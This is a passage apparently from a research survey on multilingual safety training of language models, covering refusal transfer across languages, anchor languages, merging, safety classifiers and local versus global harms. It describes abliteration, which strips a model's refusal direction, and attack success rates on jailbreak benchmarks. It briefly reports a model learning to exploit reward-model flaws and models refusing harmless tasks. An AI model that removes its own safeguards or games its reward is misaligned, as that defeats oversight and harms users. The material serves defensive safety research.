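The quality of the pairs doesn't explain these differences. The team read 100 pairs per language in English translation, and every preferred answer was a safe refusal. The rejected answers were dangerous in 93 of the English pairs and only 63 of the Latvian ones, so some Latvian pairs taught the model to prefer a refusal over a harmless answer. But French also had 63 and German only 57, and both transferred much better than Latvian. A more likely reason is that the 8B model knows little Latvian, so training on Latvian text doesn't connect to what it knows about harm in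 general.

### What the starting model may have kept

The strong results for English may depend on the models' earlier safety training. Abliteration stops a model from using one direction in its activations, the refusal direction, but the model may still be able to recognise harmful requests and word a refusal. New training would then only need to reconnect those abilities, which takes far less data than teaching them from scratch. Yoon and colleagues cite evidence that the refusal direction is shared across languages. If so, reconnecting it in English could restore refusals in every language.

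Results look very different for a model without earlier safety training. In *The Language Barrier*, Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024) started from the base version of Llama 2 7B, which had only been pretrained. They machine-translated an English dataset of safety conversations into nine other languages and fine-tuned the model on all ten, on English alone, or on Kamba (a language of Kenya) alone. The five low-resource languages were Hausa, Igbo, Kamba, Mongolian and Urdu. The harmful rate is the share of relevant answers, excluding nonsense, that are harmful.

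| Supervised fine-tuning data | Harmful rate, English | Average, five high-resource languages | Average, five low-resource languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 77.4% | 80.4% |
| English only | 43% | 65.6% | 79.6% |
| Kamba only | 79% | 74.8% | 81.0% |
| All ten languages | 52% | 57.4% | 70.6% |

These averages come from the per-language figures because Shen and colleagues report an average of 81.6% for the English-only model, while its per-language figures average 79.6%. They also report that the ten-language model gained 23.0 points in high-resource languages, but their figures give 20.0.

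English-only training halved the harmful rate in English but barely changed it in the low-resource languages. In the other high-resource languages, the average fell only from 75% to 71%. Kamba data didn't help even in Kamba, where the rate went from 74% to 75%. The ten-language mixture did better in every language except English. It also contained every example in ten languages, so here too the effect of the language shares can't be separated from the effect of the amount of data.

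Shen and colleagues attribute the gap between the groups to pretraining, since it appeared even though the fine-tuning data were balanced. To test this, they used ALMA, a version of Llama 2 with extra pretraining on multilingual text. After the same fine-tuning, its harmful rate was 2.4 points lower in both low- and high-resource languages. This is weak support for their explanation because the gap stayed the same.

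Reinforcement learning, in which a *reward model* scores the language model's answers during training, did worse than supervised fine-tuning, with harmful rates of 66.0% and 78.0%. The reward model picked the better of two answers 63.3% of the time in high-resource languages and 49.4% in low-resource ones, which is no better than chance.

Yoon and colleagues also started from a base model, Qwen3-8B-Base, and kept the total amount of data fixed. They trained two models on the same 60,000 multilingual instructions, plus another 20,000 ordinary instructions for one and 20,000 English safety examples for the other. A judge compared the models' answers to harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. It preferred the model without safety data 57.9% of the time in English, but only 41.6% of the time on average in Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic and Thai. The team thinks English safety data only weakly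 triggered refusals and caution in the other languages. The test measured helpfulness rather than harmful answers, but its results fit the pattern in Shen's.

The three experiments also differ in training method, model generation and choice of languages, so the starting point may not be the whole explanation. Still, a developer who is adding safety data to a base model shouldn't count on the transfer from English that RefusEU found, because RefusEU's setup is probably closer to repairing a model that has lost its safeguards.

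### Refusals in the wrong language

A model can have a low ASR and still refuse in a language the user didn't write in. RefusEU measured how often each model answered in the language of the prompt. The 70B models almost always did. Meta's original 8B model did so 99.8% of the time and the abliterated one 91.4%. After refusal training, the figure fell to 81.8% for the high-resource mixture, 70.6% for the one without English, 68.8% for English only and 68.4% for the balanced mixture.

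Training on data in a language didn't reliably make the model answer in that language. The balanced 8B model trained on 2,889 French refusals but answered only 22.3% of French prompts in French. After training on German alone, the model answered just 17.0% of German prompts in German. One possible cause is that both responses in a DPO pair are in the same language, so the loss doesn't directly reward answering in the right language. As training makes refusals more likely, the model may default to the refusals it already produced most readily, which are presumably in English.

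Some widely used models do the same. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B had an ASR below 2% in all 12 languages, but it almost always refused with the same English sentence. That refusal may be safe, but it's of little use to a Lithuanian speaker who asks about suicide and can't read English.

### What refusal training did to general ability

The team found that training had almost no effect on Global MMLU scores, which measure knowledge in many languages with multiple-choice questions. The 8B model averaged 52.35 before training and between 52.04 and 52.36 after it. The 70B model averaged 72.97 before and between 72.73 and 72.88 after. The balanced mixture did worst for both models, but the difference was at most about 0.3 points.

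The team also gave each model 50 short tasks per language, such as rephrasing a sentence or writing a polite request, because a multiple-choice test wouldn't show whether a model still does what it is asked. Another language model scored the answers from 1 to 5. In the low-resource languages, the 70B model's score for doing the task correctly fell from 4.15 to 3.31 after balanced training, the largest drop of the four mixtures. In Latvian it fell from 4.04 to 2.58. Fluency rose at the same time, from 4.01 to 4.46.

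The mixture that made the 70B model safest also reduced its usefulness in low-resource languages the most. RefusEU contains only harmful prompts, and every preferred answer is a refusal, so the model may have started refusing harmless tasks. The team didn't test for over-refusal.

The 8B model's scores in low-resource languages are too low to be very informative. Correctness was 2.05 before training, 1.71 after balanced training and 1.14 after English-only training. The scores for the mixture without English are even harder to use, because its fluency and correctness scores are identical in all six high-resource languages, probably due to a copying error in one set.

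### A fixed total for general preferences

In *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages*, Dang, Kreutzer and colleagues (2024) ran the kind of comparison that RefusEU lacks, although for general helpfulness rather than refusals. They trained Aya 23 8B, which supports 23 languages, on three mixtures of 50,000 prompts. The first was all English, the second was split equally among English, Vietnamese, German, Turkish and Portuguese, and the third covered all 23 languages with about 2,200 prompts each. A fourth run used 10,000 prompts in each of the 23 languages.

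They trained with DPO and with *RLOO*, a reinforcement learning method in which the model writes new answers during training and a reward model scores them. GPT-4 Turbo then compared each trained model's answers with the original model's. The table gives wins minus losses in percentage points, because the judge could also call a tie.

| Training data | DPO, 23 languages | DPO, English | RLOO, 23 languages | RLOO, English |
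|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 English prompts | 2.7 | 18.5 | 7.5 | 9.0 |
| 50,000 in five languages | 4.7 | 22.0 | 18.6 | 25.0 |
| 50,000 in 23 languages | 9.9 | 8.0 | 16.0 | 16.0 |
| 230,000 in 23 languages | 11.2 | 26.5 | 16.4 | 18.0 |

With DPO, spreading the same 50,000 prompts over 23 languages instead of one raised the average from 2.7 to 9.9. Adding 180,000 more prompts raised it only to 11.2, so the language shares mattered more than the quantity, at least at this size. With RLOO, neither adding languages beyond five nor adding data helped. The largest RLOO run got worse after half a pass over its data, and Dang and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to exploit flaws in the reward model.

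The five-language mixture also helped languages it didn't contain. With RLOO, the trained model's margin over the original model was 19.4 points in the 18 languages left out of the mixture, compared with 7.3 points in the 22 languages left out of English-only training. With DPO, the margins were only 3.8 and 2.0 points, so transfer to untrained languages depended heavily on the training method.

Spreading the prompts across languages seems to hurt English under DPO. The English margin fell from 18.5 to 8.0 as English's share of the prompts fell from 100% to about 4%. But the English test has only 200 prompts, so each margin has an error of around 12 points either way. The averages over 23 languages are more reliable.

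It is uncertain how much of this carries over to refusals. A few English examples can switch an existing refusal mechanism back on, but helpfulness has no equivalent mechanism. Dang's data also contain a cue that refusal pairs may lack. In most pairs, the rejected answer was a machine translation, while a stronger multilingual model wrote the preferred one directly in the language. Part of the gain from adding languages may come from the model learning to avoid translated-sounding text in each of them.

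### Merging models instead of mixing data

Developers can also combine languages after training. Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024), in *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, fine-tuned a separate copy of Aya 23 8B for each of six languages, with 15% safety data in each, and then merged the copies into one model. The simplest way to merge models is a weighted average of their parameters:

$$\theta_{merged} = \sum_i \alpha_i \theta_i, \quad \sum_i \alpha_i = 1$$

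Here $\theta_i$ is the set of parameters of model $i$ and $\alpha_i$ is its weight. The weights act somewhat like language shares, but the developer can change them without retraining. For the language experiment, the team used a more elaborate method called TIES. It ignores small parameter changes, finds the direction in which each parameter moved in most of the models, and averages only the changes in that direction.

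The merged model produced up to 6.6% less harmful output than a model trained on all six languages together, and its general performance was 3.8% better. Both approaches used the same data, so the difference must come from how the languages were combined, perhaps because updates for different languages interfere less when they happen in separate runs.

Merging also causes interference, though. A merge of only the English, French and Spanish models outperformed the merge of all six by about 2% on safety and 6% on general performance. The team chose those three languages because they are closely related, so the advantage could come from merging fewer models or from merging more similar ones.

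The merging method also matters. In another experiment, Aakanksha and colleagues merged a model trained only on safety data with one trained only on general data. After supervised fine-tuning, merging with TIES reduced harmful answers by 45.2% relative to the original Aya model, while ordinary mixing reduced them by 56.6%. After DPO, TIES did better than mixing (65.1% against 54.7%) but lost 7.4 points of general performance. A developer would have to test several methods, which would use up some of the time saved by not retraining.

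### When refusal training makes a model less safe

RefusEU's abliterated models gave harmful answers to more than half of the test prompts, so almost any refusal data would have helped. Models that already refuse harmful prompts have more safety to lose. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three such models on XSafety prompts with responses from OpenAI's o1-mini, so that the smaller models would learn to refuse as it does. They then measured attack success rate (ASR) on MultiJail, a set of harmful prompts in ten languages, with GPT-4o as the judge.

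| Model | Before training | After all responses | After simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% |

All three became less safe after training on the full set. Llama's increase in ASR could have been due to chance, but repeated runs confirmed the increases for the other two. The same training also raised ASR by 0.9 to 8.4 points in three models with 12 to 14 billion parameters.

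Zhang and colleagues suspect that the increase in attack success rate (ASR) came from "boundary" responses, which discuss a sensitive topic carefully instead of refusing outright, such as by weighing up controversial history or handling an unsafe role play. A judge model classed 33.1% of the responses as boundary cases and 57.2% as simple refusals. When the team trained on the simple refusals alone, ASR fell below the starting level for Llama and Qwen, and the increase for Gemma was less than half as large. The smaller dataset worked better for all three models, so adding refusal data doesn't always help.

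The team kept the same languages throughout, so the results don't show whether a different mixture would have avoided the problem, but they do show that the responses can matter more than the number of languages. Even in Swahili and Javanese, which had no training data, the effect varied with the model. Qwen's answers became more coherent, and its unsafe answers rose about as much as its nonsensical ones fell, while Llama gave about 3% fewer unsafe answers.

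The value of more data also depends on the training method. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026), a study of Hausa, found that extra, noisier data changed little under DPO but helped considerably under supervised fine-tuning. Supervised fine-tuning also made the models more fluent and led them to refuse more harmful requests, while DPO made their refusals more precise. None of the combinations produced a model that was safe, helpful and fluent in Hausa.

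## A few anchor languages or many languages

A developer who can't afford good safety data in every language can spend the whole budget on a few *anchor languages*. The evidence for this approach is mixed so far. On language tasks other than safety, spreading a fixed budget over more languages usually helped. But in RefusEU's experiments with training on one language at a time, English data often worked better in another language than that language's own data, while Latvian data transferred poorly. The result seems to depend on which anchors the developer picks and how well the model already knows the other languages.

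### What makes a good anchor

The most important criterion for an anchor language is probably how well the model handles it. *CREST* (Bansal and Mishra, 2025) tested this with a safety classifier, a small model that labels text safe or unsafe and that developers use alongside a chat model to block harmful requests and answers. Bansal and Mishra took XLM-R, an older model pretrained on 100 languages, and trained one copy on Hindi, one on Kannada and one on Sindhi. They tested each copy in 15 languages from a mostly South Asian group and scored it with F1, which here combines the share of unsafe texts that a classifier catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. On a scale from 0 to 100, the Hindi copy averaged 85.6, the Kannada copy 84.8 and the Sindhi copy 78.0.

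The copy trained on Sindhi data scored 85.6 in Sindhi, so the data weren't bad in themselves, but they helped little in the neighbouring languages. Hindi data did slightly better than Sindhi data even in Sindhi (86.1), and nearly as well as Assamese data in Assamese (83.9 against 84.7).

Language family and script have a smaller and less regular effect. In six South Asian languages, a classifier trained on Hindi scored 3.6 points higher than one trained on Chinese. In six East and Southeast Asian languages, the Chinese-trained classifier scored only 0.8 points higher. Bansal and Mishra also report steadier results for unseen languages in the Latin alphabet, such as Galician and Slovenian. Icelandic was an exception, which they attribute to XLM-R breaking its complex word endings into many fragments.

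Similarity to the target language isn't enough if the anchor has too few examples. When Idris and colleagues trained on only the most similar language for other tasks, the results were worse than with a mix of five, mainly because the single language had too little data.

High-resource anchors also cost less, because translators, annotators and judge models are all better in those languages. To translate prompts into 100 languages, Bansal and Mishra needed one set of translation systems for high-resource languages, a specialised one for Indian languages and GPT-4.1 for the other low-resource languages.

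### Grouping languages by how a model represents them

Bansal and Mishra used XLM-R's internal activations to choose their anchor languages. They translated MultiJail's 315 harmful prompts into every language and averaged the activations over each sentence, then over all the sentences in a language, to get one vector per language. They then used k-means clustering to sort the 100 vectors into eight groups of languages that XLM-R represents similarly.

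They then picked one or two languages from each group, 13 in all: English, German, Spanish, Russian, Czech, Finnish, Hindi, Tamil, Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Swahili and Filipino. They call all 13 high-resource, although other researchers class Swahili as low-resource. They translated about 30,000 labelled English examples into the other 12 languages, for a total of roughly 390,000 examples across all 13. Covering all 100 languages would have taken 3 million.

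The larger of their two classifiers averaged 86.3 in English and 84.8 in 11 low-resource languages absent from its training data. Scores in those 11 ranged from 82.6 for Icelandic to 86.3 for Javanese.

Those averages overstate how well the classifier works, because three of the six test sets (HarmBench, StrongReject and RedTeam-2K) contain only harmful prompts. A classifier that flagged everything would score 100 on them. JBB-Behaviors is a harder test because it matches 100 harmful requests with 100 harmless ones on the same topics, so flagging everything would score only 67. On this set, the classifier scored 78.1 in English and averaged 73.7 in the 11 unseen languages, a gap of 4.4 points, compared with 1.6 over all six sets.

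The same problem affects the comparison of one anchor with two. Training on Hindi and Chinese together gave higher averages than training on either alone: 87.6 in the South Asian languages and 87.4 in the East and Southeast Asian ones. But in both groups, the scores on JBB-Behaviors and Aegis, which each contain safe and unsafe texts, were lower than with the better single anchor. Part of the gain may come from the classifier flagging more texts overall, including safe ones.

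It is also unclear how much the clustering contributed, because Bansal and Mishra don't compare their 13 languages with 13 chosen more simply, such as by number of speakers. They write that they chose eight groups because "inertia", the total squared distance of the vectors from their group centres, was highest there. That can't be quite right, because inertia is highest with a single group and shrinks as groups are added. The grouping is probably a reasonable way to avoid picking four Romance languages and no African one, but there is no evidence that eight groups or these particular anchors are the best choice.

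### From two languages to twelve

In *CultureGuard*, Joshi, Paul and colleagues at Nvidia (2025) varied the number of training languages directly. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B as a safety classifier on English and Hindi, then on larger sets that each included the previous one. They tested every version in the same 17 languages, on prompts and model responses from two test sets.

| Training languages | Test languages not in training | CultureGuard, prompts | CultureGuard, responses | PolyGuardPrompts, prompts | PolyGuardPrompts, responses |
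|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (English, Hindi) | 15 | 79.1 | 80.4 | 70.7 | 68.1 |
| 4 (adds Arabic, Japanese) | 13 | 84.3 | 84.2 | 78.6 | 73.3 |
| 6 (adds Spanish, Chinese) | 11 | 84.8 | 83.9 | 78.7 | 71.6 |
| 9 (adds German, French, Thai) | 8 | 85.0 | 85.3 | 79.0 | 73.1 |
| 12 (adds Italian, Korean, Dutch) | 5 | 85.3 | 84.7 | 79.0 | 73.2 |

Averaged over the four columns, F1 rose by 5.5 points between two and four languages and by only 0.5 between four and twelve.

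Most of the gain must have been in languages that neither version had trained on, even though the averages also include trained languages. The 5.2-point rise in the first score column is an average over 17 languages, so the individual scores rose by 88 points in total. If the whole gain had come from Arabic and Japanese, each would have had to gain 44 points, which is implausible when the average was already 79.

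The team's final classifier, trained on nine languages, scored 85.2 on CultureGuard prompts in those languages. If it is the same model as the nine-language version in the table, a similar calculation gives an average of about 84.7 for the eight languages it wasn't trained on.

The experiment has two weaknesses as a guide to budgets. Joshi and colleagues don't say that they held the number of examples fixed, so the four-language version probably had about twice as much data as the two-language one. They also tried only one set of languages for each number of languages. Arabic and Japanese have different scripts and grammar from English and Hindi, so adding Dutch and German instead might have helped much less.

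### Does the result hold for assistants?

A classifier has an easier job than an assistant because it only has to recognise harm in many languages and give the same label in all of them. An assistant also has to write a suitable refusal in the user's language, or a useful answer if the request is harmless. Some RefusEU models refused nearly every harmful prompt, but often in the wrong language.

Llama 3.1 8B could also do much of the classifier's job before fine-tuning. Given the same instructions as the fine-tuned classifier, the ordinary chat version scored 77.6 on the CultureGuard prompts in nine languages. Fine-tuning on data in nine languages raised the score to 85.2. The gain from two to four training languages may therefore reflect how quickly the model adapts an existing ability to a new definition of "unsafe", rather than how quickly it learns about harm.

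The experiments on assistants fit this reading. English alone was often enough in RefusEU, whose models had previously had safety training, but even ten languages left many failures in the base model that Shen and colleagues used. Four languages may be plenty for an assistant that already refuses well, but there is little evidence that they are enough to teach refusal from scratch.

### Training on 44 languages

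Neuwinger and colleagues ran the largest test of training on many languages. They trained three chat models on MSafeTemp, their 44-language corpus, using supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO. They then measured ASR on HarmBench requests translated into the 43 non-English training languages and 16 held-out ones. None of the HarmBench requests were in the training data, so in the held-out languages both the requests and the languages were new.

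| Model | 43 trained languages, before | After | 16 held-out languages, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 10.2% | 1.1% | 11.0% | 2.3% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 24.3% | 2.8% | 15.1% | 3.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.0% | 2.0% | 16.0% | 2.1% |

In Llama, training removed about 87% of the failures in both the trained and the held-out languages. In Apertus and Olmo, it removed nearly 90% in the trained languages and nearly 80% in the held-out ones.

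For Apertus, Hausa and Zulu account for most of the gap between held-out and trained languages. ASR fell only from 11.1% to 6.9% in Hausa and from 12.4% to 9.7% in Zulu. The other 14 held-out languages averaged 1.4% after training, close to the 1.1% in the trained languages. Llama's ASR after training was also highest in Zulu, at 6.4%, although it had fallen from 26.9%.

These exceptions are more likely to have arisen because Apertus is much weaker in Hausa and Zulu than because the training data lacked a related language. Zulu had one, since Swahili is also a Bantu language. Basque has no known relatives, and Armenian and Georgian each have their own script, yet ASR in all three fell to between 1.1% and 1.7% in Apertus.

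Examples in the language itself do seem to help in such cases. Amharic and Yoruba were Apertus's two worst languages before training, at 31.8% and 26.7%. Both were in the training data, and their rates fell to 1.3% and 1.2%. If a developer can add only a few languages to a set of anchors, the ones the model is weakest in are probably a better choice than more European ones.

Training directly on a language didn't always help. In Olmo, ASR in Amharic rose from 5.8% to 23.1%, even though Amharic was one of the 44 training languages. Olmo's Amharic may have improved just enough for it to give harmful help. The figure may also be unreliable, because Neuwinger and colleagues note that the average for this version of Olmo includes at least one language with fewer than 30 usable answers, and Amharic is a likely candidate.

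All of their runs used the full set of 44 languages, so the results show that refusals transfer to new languages but not how few training languages would be enough. One of their side tests suggests it may not take many. They ran MultiJail on a public Llama 3.1 8B model trained on RefusEU, which covers only European languages. The model's ASR outside English averaged 0.0%, including in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. Their own 44-language model averaged 0.9%, and Llama without extra training averaged 3.3%.

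The RefusEU model had the lower ASR, but it may also refuse many harmless requests. Llama's low starting rate of 3.3% also made it hard to distinguish a good mixture from a very good one.

A direct comparison would train the same model on 1, 5, 13 and 44 languages, with the same seeds and the same total number of examples each time. It would need several sets of languages at each size, because the result could depend on which languages were chosen.

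### Why refusals spread to some languages and not others

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, computed the refusal direction, which abliteration targets, in 14 languages. The directions were roughly parallel, and those from English, German, Chinese and Thai each controlled refusals in the other languages too. Where a model already refuses reliably, it seems to use much the same mechanism in every language, which would help explain why English data worked so well in RefusEU.

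However, Wang and colleagues also found that models separate harmful prompts from harmless ones less clearly outside English. A model may be able to refuse in Korean but fail to detect that a Korean request is harmful. Llama 3.1 8B complied with 1.9% of harmful requests in English, 25.0% in Japanese and 29.2% in Korean. Yoruba was by far the worst, at 82.9%, and was also the worst for Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B.

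Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language of the 14, so it may have been a special case. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, repeated the analysis with Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik on Qwen2.5 14B. The table gives the share of harmful requests that the model didn't refuse, and a *silhouette score* for how well its activations separate harmful from harmless prompts. A score of 1 would mean two tight, distant groups, and a score near 0 means the groups overlap.

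| Language | Harmful requests not refused | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|
| English | 4.9% | 0.356 |
| Belarusian | 24.7% | 0.169 |
| Yoruba | 61.5% | 0.085 |
| Tajik | 92.0% | 0.065 |
| Bashkir | 87.9% | 0.046 |

Belarusian behaved like a weaker version of English, and its refusal direction was almost parallel to the English one. The Bashkir, Tajik and Yoruba directions differed substantially from English. The directions Ivanova extracted from Bashkir and Tajik had almost no reliable effect on refusals in any language, including their own.

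Ivanova also strengthened the English refusal signal inside the model and measured the effect in other languages. The share of harmful requests the model answered fell from 24% to 1% in Belarusian, but only from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik. If English training data work mainly through this signal, they will leave many failures in the languages where the model is weakest.

A related high-resource language may help a low-resource one only if the model can connect the two. Belarusian is close to Russian and also uses Cyrillic. Tajik is largely mutually intelligible with Persian but uses Cyrillic instead of Arabic script, so the model may see few word fragments that the two languages share. These examples are too few to establish the pattern.

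The figures for Bashkir and Tajik probably overstate the danger, because they count every answer that isn't a refusal, including confused or useless ones. In Belarusian, the model failed to refuse about 24% of the requests but gave harmful answers to only 16%. The study covers only one model, and Ivanova checked the translations using knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Persian rather than fluency in Bashkir, Tajik and Belarusian.

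### Using an anchor to supervise other languages

Ordinary safety training in Swahili needs good Swahili responses. Researchers have tried to replace some or all of them with the model's own behaviour in an anchor language, usually English.

**Self-distillation** uses the model's English answers as training data. In SDRRL, a 2024 method, the model answers prompts in English and a translation system converts the answers into the target language. The developer then runs ordinary SFT on all four combinations of English and target-language prompts and answers. The developer doesn't have to write the answers but still has to translate them. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* applies self-distillation to safety.

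Other teams got conflicting results with SDRRL. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) found in *MPO* that SDRRL cut Llama 3.1 8B's average ASR on MultiJail from 31.9% to 12.4%. Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Align Once, Benefit Multilingually* that SDRRL raised Gemma 2 9B's ASR from 4.4% to 20.2% in five of the languages. SDRRL also cut Qwen2.5 7B's score on the English MMLU knowledge test from 76.4 to 31.6. Training on machine-translated text seems to have damaged that model overall.

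**Reward-gap optimization**, or MPO, is the method that Zhao and colleagues propose. It starts from the gap between how probable the model finds a safe response $y_+$ and an unsafe one $y_-$ to the same request:

$$RG = \frac{1}{|y_+|}\log \pi_\theta(y_+|x) - \frac{1}{|y_-|}\log \pi_\theta(y_-|x)$$

Here $|y|$ is the length of the response in tokens. In Llama 3.1 8B the gap was 1.58 in English, so the safe response was about five times as probable per token as the unsafe one. The gap was 0.04 in Bengali, where the two responses were almost equally probable. Languages with a small gap generally had a high ASR.

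MPO trains the model to reproduce the English gap in each target language $t$:

$$\mathcal{L} = (\beta\, RG_t - RG_{en})^2 + \lVert h_{en} - h_{en}^{ref} \rVert^2$$

$RG_{en}$ comes from a frozen copy of the model, and $\beta$ is a scaling constant (1 for Llama). The second term keeps the model's internal representation of English prompts, $h_{en}$, close to the frozen copy's, so that the model doesn't get worse in English.

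Zhao and colleagues trained Llama with MPO on only 100 English preference pairs and their translations into six languages, 700 pairs in total. This lowered its attack success rate (ASR) on MultiJail from 31.9% to 6.0%, while DPO on the same pairs lowered it to 14.7%. MPO needs translations of both responses as well as the prompt, but poor translations harmed it less than they harmed the other methods, and adding pairs beyond 100 per language helped little.

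The same researchers tested other anchors by replacing the English gap with the gap from Arabic, Bengali or Swahili. They also tried fixed numbers in place of any anchor. Sorting the results by the size of the target gap makes the pattern clear:

| Target gap for every language | Llama's ASR on MultiJail |
|---|---|
| No training | 31.9% |
| Bengali's gap (about 0.04) | 58.2% |
| Swahili's gap (about 0.05) | 44.5% |
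| Fixed at 0.1 | 56.9% |
| Fixed at 0.5 | 21.2% |
| Arabic's gap (about 0.60) | 17.0% |
| Fixed at 1.0 | 7.2% |
| English's gap (about 1.58) | 6.0% |
| Fixed at 1.58 | 5.1% |
| Fixed at 2.0 | 2.1% |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that the English gap gives better supervision than a fixed number because it varies from one example to the next. Their figures hardly support this, since a fixed 1.58 gave a slightly lower ASR and almost the same score for general helpfulness (5.17 against 5.25 out of 10). In this method, English seems to be a good anchor mostly because its gap is large. But a developer can't raise the target indefinitely, since the helpfulness score fell to 4.47 at a target of 2.0.

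The best anchor also depends on the model. Qwen2.5 7B is strong in both English and Chinese, and its ASR was 30.3% with Chinese as the anchor, compared with 35.6% with English. Both figures are high partly because irrelevant answers count as failures. Qwen's Swahili answers were often off topic, and its ASR in Swahili was still 92% after training with the Chinese anchor.

This way of counting may explain why a later test found no benefit. Neuwinger and colleagues ran MultiJail on the public MPO version of Llama with their own judge, which counts only harmful answers. Outside English, an average of 3.9% of answers were harmful, compared with 3.3% for Llama without MPO. Much of the original improvement may therefore have come from replacing irrelevant answers with clear refusals, which is useful but isn't the same as preventing harm.

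**Consistency training** needs the least data. Bu and colleagues use preference pairs only in English, plus translations of the prompts. For each prompt, they take the model's internal vector at the last token of each language version, pass it through a small trainable layer and scale it to length 1. They then train the model to make these vectors point in the same direction, on the theory that if it represents a Swahili prompt like its English version, it will respond to both in the same way.

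To measure agreement, they stack the vectors into a matrix and compute its *singular values* $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$, which show how far the vectors spread along each of several perpendicular directions. The loss rewards a large first value and small others:

$$\mathcal{L}_{cons} = -\log \frac{e^{\sigma_1/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{\sigma_j/\tau}}$$

The constant τ controls how sharply the loss favours the first value and is unrelated to the sampling temperature. Suppose there are ten languages and τ = 1. If all the vectors are identical, $\sigma_1$ is 3.16, the others are 0 and the loss is 0.32. If the vectors are all perpendicular to each other, all ten values equal 1 and the loss is 2.30. Bu and colleagues add this loss, multiplied by a weight, to the usual DPO loss on the English pairs.

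They trained Qwen2.5 7B on 2,835 English pairs from the public dataset PKU-SafeRLHF, with prompts in ten languages, and ran the competing methods on the same data. The table gives the percentage of safe answers to 180 new prompts from the same dataset.

| Training | English | Swahili | Kurdish | Average of ten languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.3% | 6.1% | 12.2% | 59.6% |
| Self-distillation (SDRRL) | 57.2% | 64.4% | 61.1% | 70.3% |
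| MPO | 81.1% | 4.4% | 42.8% | 65.5% |
| DPO on English only | 99.4% | 7.2% | 17.2% | 66.4% |
| DPO with consistency loss | 99.4% | 92.8% | 97.2% | 95.9% |

Training on English data alone gave nearly perfect results in English but barely improved Swahili, so nearly all of the Swahili gain came from the consistency loss. Training with that loss used about 1.8 million tokens, more than the 0.6 million for English-only DPO but far fewer than the roughly 15 million for MPO.

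The Swahili figures probably exaggerate the change in harmful behaviour. The MPO model gave safe answers to only 4.4% of the Swahili prompts in this test, yet its ASR in Swahili on MultiJail was 0.3%. The judge's instructions for the PKU-SafeRLHF prompts also reward answers that follow the user's instructions, so the judge may have counted nonsense as unsafe. On MultiJail, the average ASR in the five languages covered by the training prompts fell from 17.3% to 10.5% with English-only DPO and to 0.7% with the consistency loss.

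The effect also extended to languages that had no prompts in training. In Korean, Italian, Javanese, Thai and Vietnamese, the average attack success rate fell from 8.1% to 3.6% with English-only DPO and to 0.5% with the consistency loss. English-only DPO cut the rate by more than half, so these languages are a fairly easy test.

Pulling the languages' representations together had mixed effects on general ability. On a multilingual version of MMLU, Qwen's score fell from 55.2 to 52.7, while Gemma 2 9B's rose from 49.3 to 54.6. Applying the loss to the final layer gave the best safety results, while applying it to a middle layer preserved more of Qwen's multilingual knowledge. These tests don't measure whether the model refuses harmless requests more often or which language it refuses in. Because it never sees a Swahili answer during training, it might refuse Swahili speakers in English.

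Developers still need to cover the weakest languages despite the savings. The results for Kurdish and Swahili come from a model trained on translated prompts in both, and none of the five languages without prompts is as poorly served as Bashkir or Zulu. For languages like Bashkir and Zulu, developers should probably supply at least translated prompts and have a speaker check them.

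## Globally shared harms and locally specific harms

A speaker of the target language can correct the wording of a translated prompt, but the idea still comes from whoever wrote the English original. Someone in Manila may make a harmful request that no English-speaking writer would think of. A developer therefore has to divide the safety budget between kinds of harm as well as between languages.

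### What counts as local

Aakanksha and colleagues had the native speakers who wrote their prompts label each one as a global or local harm. People almost everywhere recognise a *global harm*, such as a Spanish prompt that asks how many laundry capsules a person would have to eat to die. Readers can recognise a *local harm* only with knowledge of a particular culture, history or community. One Filipino prompt asks why the Badjao shouldn't get an education. The Philippine school system has left out the Badjao, an indigenous group, and a reader who had never heard of them could mistake the prompt for a clumsy question about school policy.

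Vocabulary and law can also make a harm local. The annotators' guidelines give the example of "little monkey", a pet name for a baby in some languages and a serious insult in Persian. The guidelines also class a question about the best way to consume marijuana as local because many countries allow it.

Of the 7,419 prompts in the resulting dataset, Aya Red-teaming, 34% are local.

| Language | Prompts | Local prompts | Share local |
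|---|---|---|---|
| Filipino | 1,009 | 497 | 49% |
| French | 813 | 363 | 45% |
| English | 987 | 418 | 42% |
| Spanish | 782 | 272 | 35% |
| Hindi | 915 | 307 | 34% |
| Russian | 1,007 | 260 | 26% |
| Serbian | 1,006 | 242 | 24% |
| Arabic | 900 | 170 | 19% |

These shares depend on what the writers thought of, so they don't measure how often users make such requests. There is no reason to believe Arabic speakers face fewer local harms than Filipino speakers.

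The labels are also noisy. According to the guidelines, many submissions answered the global-or-local question incorrectly. Some of the published examples are debatable too. Aakanksha and colleagues illustrate local harm with a request for instructions on seppuku, a Japanese form of ritual suicide, but most people anywhere would recognise a request for a suicide method as harmful. One of their French local prompts asks for ideas on exposing the incompetence of the French police and cutting their funding, which many people would call ordinary political campaigning.

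### Training on one kind of harm

The same 2024 study appears to be the only one that trained a model on global harms alone, local harms alone and both together. The team took 100 seed prompts per language, 50 global and 50 local, in English, French, Spanish, Hindi, Russian and Arabic. Command R+, a multilingual model from Cohere, rephrased them into many more prompts. Command R+ and a 35-billion-parameter version of Aya 23 both answered every prompt, and GPT-4 picked the better answer to make a preference pair. This produced 5,457 safety examples, about nine per seed.

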